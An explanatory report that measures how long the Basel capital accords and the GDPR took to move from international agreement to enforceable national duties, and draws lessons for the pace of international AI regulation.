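# How long international risk rules take to bind, and what that suggests for AI regulation

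## What it means for an international risk rule to bind

International rules on financial risk usually begin as agreements among officials and later become enforceable law, country by country. The best-known examples are the Basel accords, which set out how much of a bank's funding should come from its owners. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on these standards but has no power to make law.

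International rules for artificial intelligence would probably have to go through the same stages, from agreement to national law to the day the duties begin. If governments agreed on AI rules today, when could anyone enforce them against a company? AI has few completed cases, while banking has about fifty years of them, many with published dates for each stage. In both fields, large firms work across borders while the authorities that can punish them mostly do not. Whether the fields are similar enough to base an estimate for AI on banking needs testing.

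A 2024 case study of the Basel accords was meant to inform standards for AI and biosecurity. A researcher spent about six weeks studying the accords with support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had called for case studies of standards. The case study is mostly about how regulators reach consensus, which it found takes many years. A planner needs to know how many years, and which events mark the start and end of that period.

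### The Basel Committee and the failure of Herstatt

On 26 June 1974 the West German bank supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank, but the supervisor acted after German banks had closed for the day, while New York was still open. By then several banks had paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks, and they never received the dollars it owed them in return.

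*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) uses the Bank of England's files to trace what happened after the failure. New York banks held back payments until they could see enough money in the relevant accounts, and the city's clearing process, by which banks settle what they owe each other, ran until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days. On 1 July the New York Clearing House made international payments recallable until the next business day. This kept New York working but left banks elsewhere unsure whether money they had received was theirs. London's clearing banks protested by telex on 16 July, and Dutch bankers protested a week later. Schroders, a London bank, reported that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

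No single supervisor was responsible for that whole chain. Much of Herstatt's currency trading had gone through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, according to *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), a lecture by three members of the Basel Committee's secretariat. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, set up the Committee at the end of 1974. *History*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee in Basel, also cites the collapse of Franklin National Bank in the United States as a prompt. The Committee first met in February 1975. It says it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which are countries or blocs, such as the European Union, that make their own banking law.

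### What a capital requirement does

The Committee's most prominent standards concern capital, which for most purposes means the owners' money in a bank. Esho and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100 of loans, funded by 90 of deposits and 10 from its owners. The table shows how a small loss and a large one would affect that bank.

| | At the start | After a loss of 3 | After a loss of 10 |
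|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Deposits | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Owners' money | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Owners' money as a share of loans | 10% | 7.2% | 0% |

When borrowers fail to repay, the bank writes down its loans but still owes its depositors the full 90. The loss comes out of the owners' money immediately and automatically. After a loss of 10, the owners have nothing left, and any further loss falls on depositors. Depositors who suspect losses that large have good reason to withdraw their money before others do, which is how a bank run starts.

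A capital requirement puts a floor under the owners' share well before it reaches zero. It is the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that the owners must fund. To find the risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects how risky it is, and adds up the results:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Suppose that every loan in the table carries a weight of 100%. After the loss of 3 the bank could still repay every depositor, yet its ratio is 7 ÷ 97, or 7.2%, and it is in breach. A supervisor can step in while there is still a cushion. Safer assets need less: Esho and colleagues give the example of a home loan of 100 Swiss francs with a weight of 30%, for which the minimum is 30% × 100 × 8%, or 2.4 francs. (The actual standard is more complicated. Certain debts that rank behind depositors can count towards the 8%, but common equity, the owners'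 money in the strict sense, has to make up at least 4.5 percentage points of it. A separate rule sets a minimum of 3% without any risk weights.)

The bank in breach has two obvious ways to comply again. Its owners can put in another 0.76, or it can shrink its loans from 97 to 87.5 and use the proceeds to repay deposits. Raising money takes time, and shrinking the loan book hurts borrowers. A regulator who raises the minimum therefore has a reason to warn banks in advance and to move in steps, so some of the delay in capital rules is deliberate.

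### From standard to law

A bank that falls below the Basel minimum breaks no law unless its own jurisdiction has made the minimum law. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force." Members commit to putting each standard into effect at home within a timeframe that the Committee sets, and they are expected to do so through "each jurisdiction's rule-making process". They can go further than the standard. If a member misses the date, the Committee can report it but cannot fine the member or its banks.

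The bodies that agree on a Basel standard cannot always enact it themselves. Central banks and supervisors sit on the Basel Committee and decide by consensus. In some jurisdictions the supervisor can then write the rule itself, subject to consultation, but in others a legislature has to pass it, and legislators who had no seat on the Committee may want changes.

A rule binds a firm when the firm has a legal duty to follow it and an authority can act on a breach. A country's signature on an international agreement is not enough by itself, and neither is a duty that no authority can enforce or a standard that a supervisor recommends but cannot impose.

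### Five intervals and how they fit together

Five intervals between officials noticing a problem and an authority first acting against a firm are worth measuring separately.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement lag | officials recognise the problem | they have an agreed international text |
| Enactment lag | they have an agreed international text | a given jurisdiction has final law |
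| Notice period | that jurisdiction has final law | the law's duties first apply |
| Phase-in | the duties first apply | the rule reaches full strength, on a schedule in the rule itself |
| Enforcement lag | the duties first apply | an authority takes its first formal action under the rule |

The agreement lag has the least certain starting point. For the first capital accord, of July 1988, the lag is fourteen years if measured from Herstatt's failure and roughly half that if measured from the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. Either date is defensible, but only the later one relates to the problem the accord was meant to solve, which was the erosion of big banks' capital. The Basel Committee says its concern about that erosion grew with the debt crisis. Goodhart, an economist who wrote a history of the Committee's early years, finds that after Herstatt the governors were thinking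 mainly about the collapse itself, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last.

The end of the agreement lag is easier to date than the start, but there is still some choice. For Basel III, the accord that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, governors and heads of supervision announced the higher minimums in September 2010, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed them in November, and the Committee issued the text in mid-December. Publication of the text is the most useful end point, because national officials can then start drafting from it.

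An enactment lag applies to one jurisdiction, so a single Basel standard can have more than two dozen of them. A claim that the standard "took four years" to become law is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the figure is for the fastest member, the slowest, or something in between. The claim also assumes that members enacted the full standard. *International Banking Regulation* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the accords, quotes earlier research that describes adoption outside the main financial centres as often "shallow and highly selective". A country can therefore have an early date for final law even though that law omits much of the standard.

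The notice period and the phase-in are both planned, and they are easy to confuse. A firm has no duty under the new law during a notice period, but it already has a reduced duty during a phase-in. For example, if a law starts with a minimum of 4% and rises to 8% over four years, a bank with 3% is in breach on the first day. The Basel Committee makes a similar distinction in its monitoring, counting members that have published a rule separately from those in which the rule has taken effect.

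The timeline below shows an imaginary standard in one country, in months from the recognition of the problem.

```
Month             0           36      60  72 81       108
Agreement lag     |-----------|
Enactment lag                 |-------|
Notice period                         |---|
Enforcement lag                           |--|
Phase-in                                  |-----------|
```

Agreement, enactment and notice happen one after another, so the rule binds after 36 + 24 + 12 = 72 months. The enforcement lag and the phase-in both start then and run at the same time. The authority takes its first formal action at month 81, and the rule reaches full strength at month 108. Adding all five intervals gives 117 months, which doesn't correspond to any event because the last two intervals overlap.

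The answer to the opening question also depends on whether governments have already agreed a text. If they agreed one today, the agreement lag would be over. In the imaginary country, an authority could enforce the rule after 36 months, once the enactment lag and the notice period had passed, but would first do so after 45. Anyone asking before there is an agreement has to add the agreement lag, which has the least reliable starting date of the intervals.

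Rules do not always follow this sequence. A country can legislate before any international text exists, in which case its enactment lag is negative. An authority may also never act formally, because every firm complies or because it prefers to raise problems privately, and then only a minimum for the enforcement lag is known. Bank supervisors correct many problems in private, so the first public action against a bank can come well after the rule began to change what banks do.

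Slippage, the gap between the date first planned for a stage and the date it happened, is needed to tell whether anything went wrong, because none of these lengths shows that. If the law in the example had always set month 72 as the start, the twelve months of notice are a choice and the slippage is zero. If the plan was month 60 but the country started in month 72, the slippage is twelve months. Slippage has to be measured from the original date, because otherwise a government could erase it by announcing a new deadline shortly before missing the old one.

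Slippage at one stage does not have to carry over to the next. Suppose the imaginary country starts a year late, at month 84, but keeps month 108 as the date for full strength. The phase-in shrinks from 36 months to 24, and the slippage at full strength is zero. If the country instead delays the whole schedule by a year, full strength also comes a year late. Adding up the slippage at successive stages would then count the same year twice.

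### A test on the EU's data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations handle personal data, is a good test of the definitions because its dates are unusually well documented. The legislative dates come from the European Commission's *Data protection* page, and the enforcement dates from regulators, a court and legal commentators.

| Date | Event |
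|---|---|
| 4 November 2010 | European Commission sets out a "comprehensive approach" to data protection |
| 25 January 2012 | Commission proposes the reform |
| 27 April 2016 | Parliament and Council adopt the regulation |
| 24 May 2016 | Regulation enters into force |
| 25 May 2018 | Its duties apply |
| 6 July 2018 | UK authority issues an enforcement notice |
| 17 July 2018 | Portuguese authority fines a hospital €400,000 |
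| 21 January 2019 | French authority fines Google €50 million |
| 19 June 2020 | France's highest administrative court rejects Google's appeal |

A statement that the GDPR took a given number of years has no meaning unless it names the start and end events. Companies had two years and one month to prepare between the regulation's adoption and the day its duties applied. A campaigner who complained about Google on that day waited eight months for the resulting fine. Counted from the Commission's proposal in January 2012, the same fine took seven years, more than ten times as long.

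The agreement lag was about five and a half years if the problem dates from the 2010 paper, and four years and three months if it dates from the proposal. The enactment lag was nil because an EU regulation is law as soon as it enters into force. Article 99 of the GDPR, reproduced on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, makes the text "directly applicable in all Member States". The notice period was two years and one month. There was no phase-in, since Article 99 gives one date for the whole regulation. There was also no slippage at that stage, as the duties applied on 25 May 2018, the date set in the 2016 text.

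The GDPR's lack of an enactment lag limits its use as a guide to international rules in general. The EU has its own legislature, and most international bodies do not. Even the EU's earlier data protection law, of October 1995, was a directive, which member states had three years to write into national law. A Basel standard is closer to that directive than to the GDPR, and weaker than either, because no court can hold a country to it.

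The enforcement lag is harder to pin down than the public record first suggests. Google's fine is the best-known case. *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), a statement by the French authority (the CNIL) republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), shows what happened in the eight months between the first complaint and the fine. Two campaign groups complained on 25 and 28 May 2018, one of them on behalf of 10,000 people. On 1 June the CNIL sent the complaints to its counterparts in other countries, because under the GDPR a company with a main establishment in the EU answers chiefly to the authority in that country, and Google's European headquarters were in Ireland. After discussion, the authorities found no grounds to treat the Irish office as a main establishment, since it did not make the relevant decisions, so the CNIL could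 act alone. In September it inspected the service online by following the steps a user takes to set up a Google account on an Android phone, and it reached its decision in January. The case moved quickly, helped by complaints that arrived in the first days and by evidence that anyone with a phone could see.

Regulators had already acted under the GDPR before Google's fine. National Law Review's *GDPR Enforcement Action That Did Not Involve a Data Breach* describes the Portuguese hospital's fine, which came 53 days after the duties began, as the first monetary penalty under the regulation. Humphreys' *ICO issues first enforcement notice under GDPR* reports an even earlier action by the UK authority, a notice of 6 July 2018 against AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had handled voters' data for campaigns in the Brexit referendum. Enforcement lag here means the time to the first formal action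 of any kind, so the GDPR's lag was at most 42 days. The eight-month figure is the time to the first *large fine*, which is a valid measure if it is labelled that way.

The lag needs the words "at most" because regulators can enforce a rule without announcing it. News of the British notice came out on 20 September, eleven weeks after its date. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* reported that the Portuguese authority had not published its decision when the hospital announced that it would contest the fine. If there was an earlier action that nobody publicised, the lag was shorter.

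A formal action also does not always force a firm to act immediately. AggregateIQ appealed on 30 July and did not have to comply while the appeal was pending, according to Mondaq's *ICO takes enforcement action against Brexit campaigners*. Google also appealed, arguing among other things that only the Irish authority could act against it. The Conseil d'État, the French court in the last row of the table, rejected that argument in June 2020. Gibson Dunn's *GDPR Update* (2020) notes that the fine then became final, with no further appeal in France. If only final penalties count, the delay in Google's case was 25 months from the start of the duties, or more than nine and a half years from the Commission's 2010 paper.

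The definition still measures the time to the authority's first action, because that action shows that the authority will use its powers, whereas the length of an appeal depends on the courts and on how hard the firm fights. The first action does not show that those powers work well. In July 2023, five years after the GDPR began to apply, the Commission proposed additional procedural rules for enforcing it, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on them only in June 2025.

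## Planned delay: the schedules of Basel I, II and III

The agreed text of most Basel standards sets a timetable of several years, whereas the GDPR took full effect on the first day it applied. A country that followed the timetable exactly took four and a half years to apply the 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, in full, and would have taken eight years to do the same for Basel III. The table gives the timetables of the four capital packages agreed between 1988 and 2010, and the dates when some of the largest jurisdictions applied them.

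| Package | Agreed text | Planned start | Planned full strength | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | July 1988 | End of 1990 (interim minimum) | End of 1992 | US rules final in 1989; large G10 banks at 8% by September 1993 |
| Basel II | June 2004 | End of 2006; end of 2007 for the most advanced methods | End of 2009 | EU: January 2007, advanced methods January 2008; US: second quarter of 2014 |
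| Basel 2.5 | July 2009 | End of 2011 | End of 2011 | EU and Japan: end of 2011; US: main rule not final until June 2012 |
| Basel III (capital) | December 2010 | January 2013 | January 2019 | Japan: March 2013; EU: January 2014; US: January 2014 for the largest banks, 2015 for the rest |

### Basel I: time to raise capital

In the early 1980s the capital of the big international banks was falling. In response, many European countries weighted a bank's assets by risk, while US regulators required capital to be a minimum share of total assets, whatever their risk. As the Federal Reserve's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992) explains, the US approach encouraged banks to sell safe assets and move business off their balance sheets. In 1983 Congress told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to press other countries on bank capital. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a common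 standard in January 1987, and Japan then accepted broadly the same terms. The Basel Committee published a proposal that December and had a final text seven months later.

That text, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach 8%. At first there was no formal minimum, although some countries thought 5% a reasonable short-term target for the weakest banks. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990, with a looser definition of capital than the final one. In this report's terms, countries had about two and a half years to make law and give notice, followed by a two-year phase-in.

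The Committee said that banks with capital ratios below 8% would not have to take "immediate or precipitate action", but those still building up capital were not to let their levels fall in the meantime, even temporarily. Governments also needed time, especially those that had to legislate.

US regulators finalised their rules in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The European Community adopted its own version that year. But in June 1992 the Federal Reserve found that several of the twenty foreign countries in its survey that followed the accord were still finishing their rules. In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum. The timetable seems to have held, although this confirmation came nine months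 after the deadline and does not show when the last bank met the minimum.

### Basel II: a start date that kept moving

Basel I had only five risk weights, so a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. In June 1999 the Committee proposed a replacement, which became Basel II. It allowed banks to use their own estimates of risk if their supervisor approved. It also required capital for operational risk, such as the risk of fraud or failed systems, and set standards for supervisors' reviews and public disclosure.

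The first detailed proposals for Basel II, in January 2001, had a start date of 2004, according to *The Global Implementation of Basel II*, a paper for the G24 group of developing countries. The proposals drew more than 250 comments. By June the Basel Committee had moved the start to 2005, as its *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001) announced, and a year later the Committee (2002) moved it to the end of 2006. Its *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (2004) then gave the most advanced methods an extra year. The start therefore slipped by about two years for the simpler methods and about three for the advanced ones, all before there was a final text.

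In 2003 the Committee postponed the final Basel II text from the end of that year to mid-2004, according to Risk.net's *Basel Accord finalisation delayed by six months* (2003). The start date did not change, so banks and supervisors had two and a half years to build new systems instead of the three they had expected.

Basel II also had an unusual phase-in, because banks that used their own estimates could expect their capital requirements to fall. The Committee limited the fall for banks on the advanced methods, whose requirement could be no lower than 90% of the old one in 2008 and 80% in 2009. A bank that needed 8 units of capital under Basel I and only 6 by its own estimates would have had to hold 7.2 in the first year and 6.4 in the second. Unlike the Basel I schedule, which gave banks time to raise capital, this one protected depositors from a sudden drop in it.

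In June 2005 the Committee's chairman, Jaime Caruana, told Reuters, "I don't expect a delay" (interview carried by Dawn), but the United States soon fell behind. Its regulators had planned a trial year from January 2007, in which banks would calculate their capital under both accords (joint statement, OCC website). The final US rule did not come until 7 December 2007, almost three and a half years after the international text (OCC, *Basel II* page).

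In September 2011 every US bank that had to adopt Basel II was still in the trial and still reporting its official ratios under Basel I, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on Basel III implementation* (2011). The report lists the US rule as "in force" because the regulation had taken effect, although it did not yet determine any bank's minimum capital. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) announced the first eight groups to pass the trial, with effect from the second quarter of 2014, more than six years after the planned date.

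Adoption elsewhere was quicker but uneven. The Basel Committee's *Report to G20 Leaders on Basel III implementation* (2012) found that 21 of 27 member countries had fully implemented Basel II by the end of May 2012. Argentina, China, Turkey and the United States were still working on it, and Indonesia and Russia had implemented only the capital requirements.

### Basel 2.5 and Basel III

The financial crisis led to two further packages. The first, informally called Basel 2.5, was a quick repair of Basel II in July 2009. It raised capital requirements for market risk and for securitisations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. It had a single deadline, the end of 2011, and no long phase-in. By the end of May 2012, 20 of the 27 members had final rules in force.

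Basel III, published in December 2010, set a minimum for common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on payouts such as dividends. Countries had two years, until 1 January 2013, to put the rules into law. Banks then had six more years to meet the requirements in full, and the buffer started only in 2016.

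Other parts of the package had their own dates. The liquidity coverage ratio, due in 2015, requires a bank to hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to survive 30 days of stress. The net stable funding ratio, due in 2018, limits how far a bank can fund long-term assets with money that lenders can soon withdraw. Supervisors wanted an observation period for both, to collect data before a minimum applied, so a bank could know about the funding ratio for seven years before it had to meet it. They did much the same with the new leverage ratio, the minimum that ignores risk weights. The timetable in the BIS's *Financial regulatory reform* has a trial period, adjustments in early 2017 and a requirement from January 2018.

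In the United States, the Federal Reserve's board approved the capital rules on 2 July 2013, and the minimums began to apply to the largest banks on 1 January 2014, according to the Federal Reserve's *Application of the Revised Capital Framework to the Capital Plan*. The enactment lag was a little over two and a half years and the notice period six months. CSFME's *In with the New* reports that all other banks had until January 2015. For the largest banks, the slippage from the international date of January 2013 was one year. In an October 2012 statement from the Basel Committee (2012), its chairman, Stefan Ingves, had already conceded that not every jurisdiction would be ready.

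### What a faster schedule would have cost

The case for a slow schedule is that it gives banks time to raise their capital ratios by retaining profits, which take years to build up. If the deadline is close, banks have to rely more on selling new shares and cutting lending.

In February 2010 the heads of the Basel Committee and of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, set up the Macroeconomic Assessment Group to estimate the economic cost of moving to the stricter rules. Stephen Cecchetti of the BIS led the group, which included economic modellers from central banks and regulators in 15 countries and from several international institutions. It published its first results that August, in an interim version of *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010).

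Most of the modelling had two steps. Members first estimated how far a rise of one percentage point in banks' target ratio would raise interest rates on loans and reduce lending. They then put these estimates into the models central banks use to forecast the economy. The group illustrated the first step with a simple bank that pays 5% on its debt and 15% on its capital. Moving 1% of its funding from debt to capital costs it 1% × (15% − 5%), or 0.1% of its assets. If two thirds of its assets are loans and it recovers the whole cost from borrowers, loan rates rise by 0.1 ÷ ⅔, or 0.15 percentage points.

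The interim study ran 89 models with phase-ins of two, four and six years, and found little difference between four and six. In December the Macroeconomic Assessment Group ran 97 models and added an eight-year case to match the schedule governors had agreed in September. It also worked out that large banks needed another 1.3 points of common equity to reach 7%, since they averaged 5.7% on the new definitions. The table shows the median estimates for closing that gap.

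| Length of phase-in | Largest fall in GDP, compared with no new rules | Time until the largest fall | Reduction in annual growth until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.29% | 2½ years | 0.11 points |
| Four years | 0.25% | 4½ years | 0.05 points |
| Eight years | 0.22% | 8¾ years | 0.03 points |

Extending the phase-in from two years to eight reduced the loss at its worst point by 0.07% of GDP. The group wrote that the amounts "do not differ greatly". Even this small gap is uncertain, because the set of models changed between the two reports and individual results varied much more than the medians. For the eight-year case, the middle three fifths of the models estimated a loss of 0.07% to 0.30% for each extra point of capital, and several estimated more than 0.50%.

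The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, estimated that a rise of two points, along with other reforms, would leave GDP in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years. The comparable official figure was 0.38%. The estimates differ partly because the institute compared the new rules with a world in which banks went back to borrowing as heavily as before the crisis.

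### Leaving a known risk in place

A long phase-in leaves banks short of capital that regulators have already decided they need. If the gap closes steadily over eight years, it averages half its original size, which is roughly as much exposure as four years with the whole gap open. A two-year schedule leaves the equivalent of one year. The slower schedule therefore adds the equivalent of about three years at the old level of capital, and the group estimated that it reduces the loss of output at the worst point by 0.07% of GDP. The group acknowledged that this estimate leaves out any benefit from having fewer crises, and expected the benefits of much stronger capital to more than offset the costs of the transition.

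Defenders of long phase-ins reply that banks would respond to a short deadline by cutting loans. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 5.7 that can retain 0.2 of profit a year would have equity of 7.3 after eight years, enough to meet the 7% target without cutting its assets. After two years it would have only 6.1, and would have to raise another 0.9 from investors or reduce its risk-weighted assets to about 87, a cut of 13%. If most large banks are making cuts at the same time, a borrower that one of them turns away can't easily go to another.

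The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's interim results give some support for this. In the four-year case, the models that let banks ration credit, instead of only charging more for it, gave a median loss of 0.32% of GDP for each point of capital, twice the overall median. The group thought this might be because those models drew on past recessions in which banks were in trouble. If central banks cut interest rates in response, the loss fell to 0.17%, but rates in 2010 were already so low that there was little room to cut them. The group also expected a longer schedule to help in ways its models left out, for example by giving investors time to absorb new bank shares.

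The study's case against immediate compliance is stronger than its case for eight years. A four-year phase-in would have achieved most of the reduction in the yearly drag on growth, lowering it from 0.11 points to 0.05, and would have closed the gap in half the time. The rest of the argument for eight years comes from caution about a weak recovery and from effects that nobody had measured.

### A rule that the crisis overtook

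Credit markets seized up in August 2007, just over eight years after the first Basel II proposal. The simpler methods in Basel II had been due to take effect about eight months earlier, but the advanced ones, which regulators wanted large banks to use, were not due until the end of the year. The United States still had no final rule. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the largest American commercial banks were still calculating their minimum capital under the 1988 accord.

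Faster adoption of Basel II might not have prevented the crisis, because the rules were not designed to make banks hold more capital overall. In 2004 the Basel Committee restated its aim to "broadly maintain the aggregate level" of requirements while rewarding banks that adopted the advanced methods. The requirement was going down for some assets at the centre of the crisis. In 2002 the Committee planned to cut the standard risk weight on home loans from 50% to 40%, which would have lowered the minimum capital behind a loan of 100 from 4 to 3.2.

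The Basel Committee's own account of what went wrong supports this. It says banks entered the crisis with "too much leverage and inadequate liquidity buffers". Basel II had neither a leverage ratio nor a minimum liquidity requirement. The Committee had to revise Basel II's treatment of complex securitisations and trading in July 2009, before some members had adopted the original rules. It also says that at the height of the crisis many people lost faith in the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported. Basel II had given banks' own estimates a larger role in those ratios.

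Full adoption of Basel II on the original date of 2004 would not have given the banking system much more capital to absorb losses, and it would probably not have prevented the crisis. It would have closed some gaps in Basel I, which required no capital for promises to lend that lasted a year or less. Banks had made many such promises to off-balance-sheet vehicles that held securitised loans, and Basel II required a small amount of capital for them. Better disclosure and tougher reviews by supervisors might also have exposed some of the weaker banks. The slow American rollout may even have kept some banks' capital higher, since the old minimum stayed in place.

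The long negotiation had a different drawback. For almost six years the Committee worked on measuring risk more precisely, while the overall amount of capital stayed roughly where it was and liquidity had no international minimum. The number of years until Basel II applied does not capture this drawback, because a rule can take effect on schedule and still address the wrong problem.

### Reaching agreement before and after 2008

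Agreement came much faster after the 2007–08 financial crisis than it had for Basel I or II. Basel 2.5 was ready ten months after Lehman's failure and Basel III after 27 months, or about 40 months counting from August 2007. Basel I took six or seven years from the debt crisis of the early 1980s. Basel II did not follow any single crisis, but it took five years from first proposal to final text.

The difference probably owes more to political pressure than to the number of countries involved. In June 2010, G20 finance ministers asked the Committee to agree on rules in time for their leaders' summit that November, according to the G20 Research Group, and the governors announced the new minimums in September. The number of countries does not explain the difference, since twelve agreed on Basel I and the Committee had 27 member jurisdictions by the time of Basel III.

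Like a crisis, prior agreement among a few countries or postponing hard questions can speed up the last stage. Basel I went from public proposal to final text in seven months, compared with twelve for Basel III, because the United States, Britain and Japan had already settled the main points among themselves. Basel III was quick partly because the Committee put off some of the hardest questions. It left the liquidity and leverage standards open to revision during their trial periods, and did not finish the post-crisis reforms until 2017.

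Basel III was agreed faster than Basel I but took longer to phase in. Basel I allowed four and a half years from the agreed text to full effect, and Basel III allowed eight. Basel III was due to be complete in January 2019, a little over ten years after Lehman's failure, and the phase-in schedule made up nearly four fifths of that time.

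## Delay beyond the schedule in banking and other financial rules

Banks in the largest economies began to apply Basel III's 2010 capital rules within about two years of the planned date. The rest of Basel III has taken far longer. The Basel Committee finished it on 7 December 2017 and asked members to apply it from January 2022, but in early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule. British banks were due to start applying it in January 2027, five years late.

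### The 2017 package

After the crisis, the Committee found that banks with similar assets could report very different amounts of risk-weighted assets. The 2017 package restricted banks' use of their own estimates for credit risk and ended it for operational risk. It also introduced an "output floor", which prevents a bank that uses its own estimates from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure that the Committee's standard weights would give.

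A bank's loans might count as 100 under the standard weights but only 60 by its own estimates. Without the floor, the bank would need capital of at least 8% of 60, or 4.8. With the floor at 72.5%, it would need 8% of 72.5, or 5.8. The Committee planned to raise the floor in steps, from 50% in 2022 to 72.5% in 2027, so this bank would have needed no extra capital until the fourth year, when the floor was due to pass 60%.

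New rules on market risk, the risk of losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades, were due to start on the same day and were already late. The Committee had published a first version in January 2016, to take effect in 2019. Banks complained about several parts of it, including a test that they said many sound models would fail. The Committee moved the start to 2022 and issued a revised text in January 2019.

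In March 2020 the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the Committee, moved every date back by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on responding to the pandemic. The package would now start in January 2023, and the output floor would apply in full from January 2028.

Most members also missed the revised start date. By the end of September 2025, almost three years after that date, the credit-risk and operational-risk rules and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of 27 member jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40% (Basel Committee, 2025). Over 40% of members had brought the final standards into effect within the previous twelve months. Much of that increase probably came from a single EU law, since eight of the member countries belong to the EU.

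Few new laws were on the way to keep up that pace. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), its running record of adoption, shows that in those twelve months only one more member finished publishing all its rules and one other published its market-risk rules. Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* found that only about a third of members had every revised standard fully in force. Seven lacked even a draft for at least one standard. Turkey and India had none of the revised rules in full effect.

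Members' own forecasts were too optimistic. riskcompliance.biz's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024) reported that in mid-2024 the oversight group expected around two thirds of members to have all or most of the standards in place by the end of that year, and that the others planned to follow in 2025. On 9 March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the standards or would do so "shortly", according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The group asked the rest, which had told it their plans, to finish "as soon as possible" but set no new deadline.

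### The United States: nine years without a final rule

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) write American capital rules together. They published their first proposal to implement the 2017 package on 27 July 2023, seven months after the rules were due to take effect. It set a start date of July 2025 and a three-year phase-in. The agencies estimated that it would raise the affected banking groups' common equity requirements by 16%. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the board's work on bank supervision, voted against it.

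Large banks and their trade associations fought the proposal hard. They ran television advertisements, some during football games, warning that ordinary borrowers would pay more for mortgages and business loans. They also prepared to sue, arguing that the agencies had not published the data behind their estimates. Some critics had no stake in bank profits. Housing groups worried about the treatment of mortgages, and wind and solar developers worried about the capital that banks would need for a common form of green investment. The agencies extended the comment period by almost seven weeks and collected more data.

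In March 2024 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told Congress to expect large changes. That September Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, set out a plan to cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%. The FDIC's board was divided over the plan, and the agencies never formally proposed it. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, Barr left the supervision post in February 2025, and Bowman took over in June.

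The new officials started again. Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says US Regulators Reached Consensus on Basel Plan* (2026) reported in February that the agencies had agreed on an approach and wanted to publish it by the end of March. They published three proposals by that date and withdrew the 2023 version, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains. Roland's *US Fed’s Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital* (2026) reports that Bowman expected the new rules, together with changes to an extra requirement for the biggest banks, to lower large banks' capital requirements "by a small amount".

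The main proposal had a five-year phase-in but no start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that a bank's risk managers struggle to get money and staff for a project without a deadline. One element did have a start date, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter. Regional banks would have to start counting unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital from January 2027.

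On 1 December 2026 Bowman told a House committee that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, told the same committee that the agencies were aiming for the end of the year. No final rule had appeared by 6 December. According to Gayed, the Federal Reserve's board was due to vote on a final rule on 10 December. If all three agencies adopt it that day, the American enactment lag will be nine years and three days, compared with about two and a half years for the 2010 package.

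The table divides those nine years into four periods.

| Period | Approximate length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to July 2023 | 68 months | No American proposal |
| July 2023 to September 2024 | 13 months | First proposal, industry campaign, plan for a weaker version |
| September 2024 to March 2026 | 18 months | Plan dropped, new officials, new proposals |
| March to December 2026 | 9 months | Public comment and work on the final rules |

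The fight over the 2023 proposal, the best-known part of the story, began after almost two thirds of the time had passed. Some of the reasons for the slow start are clear. In 2018 and 2019 the agencies were busy loosening other rules for mid-sized banks, then the pandemic arrived, and from October 2021 to July 2022 the Federal Reserve had no vice chair for supervision. Even if the agencies had adopted the 2023 proposal unchanged, American banks would have started applying it 42 months after the original international date.

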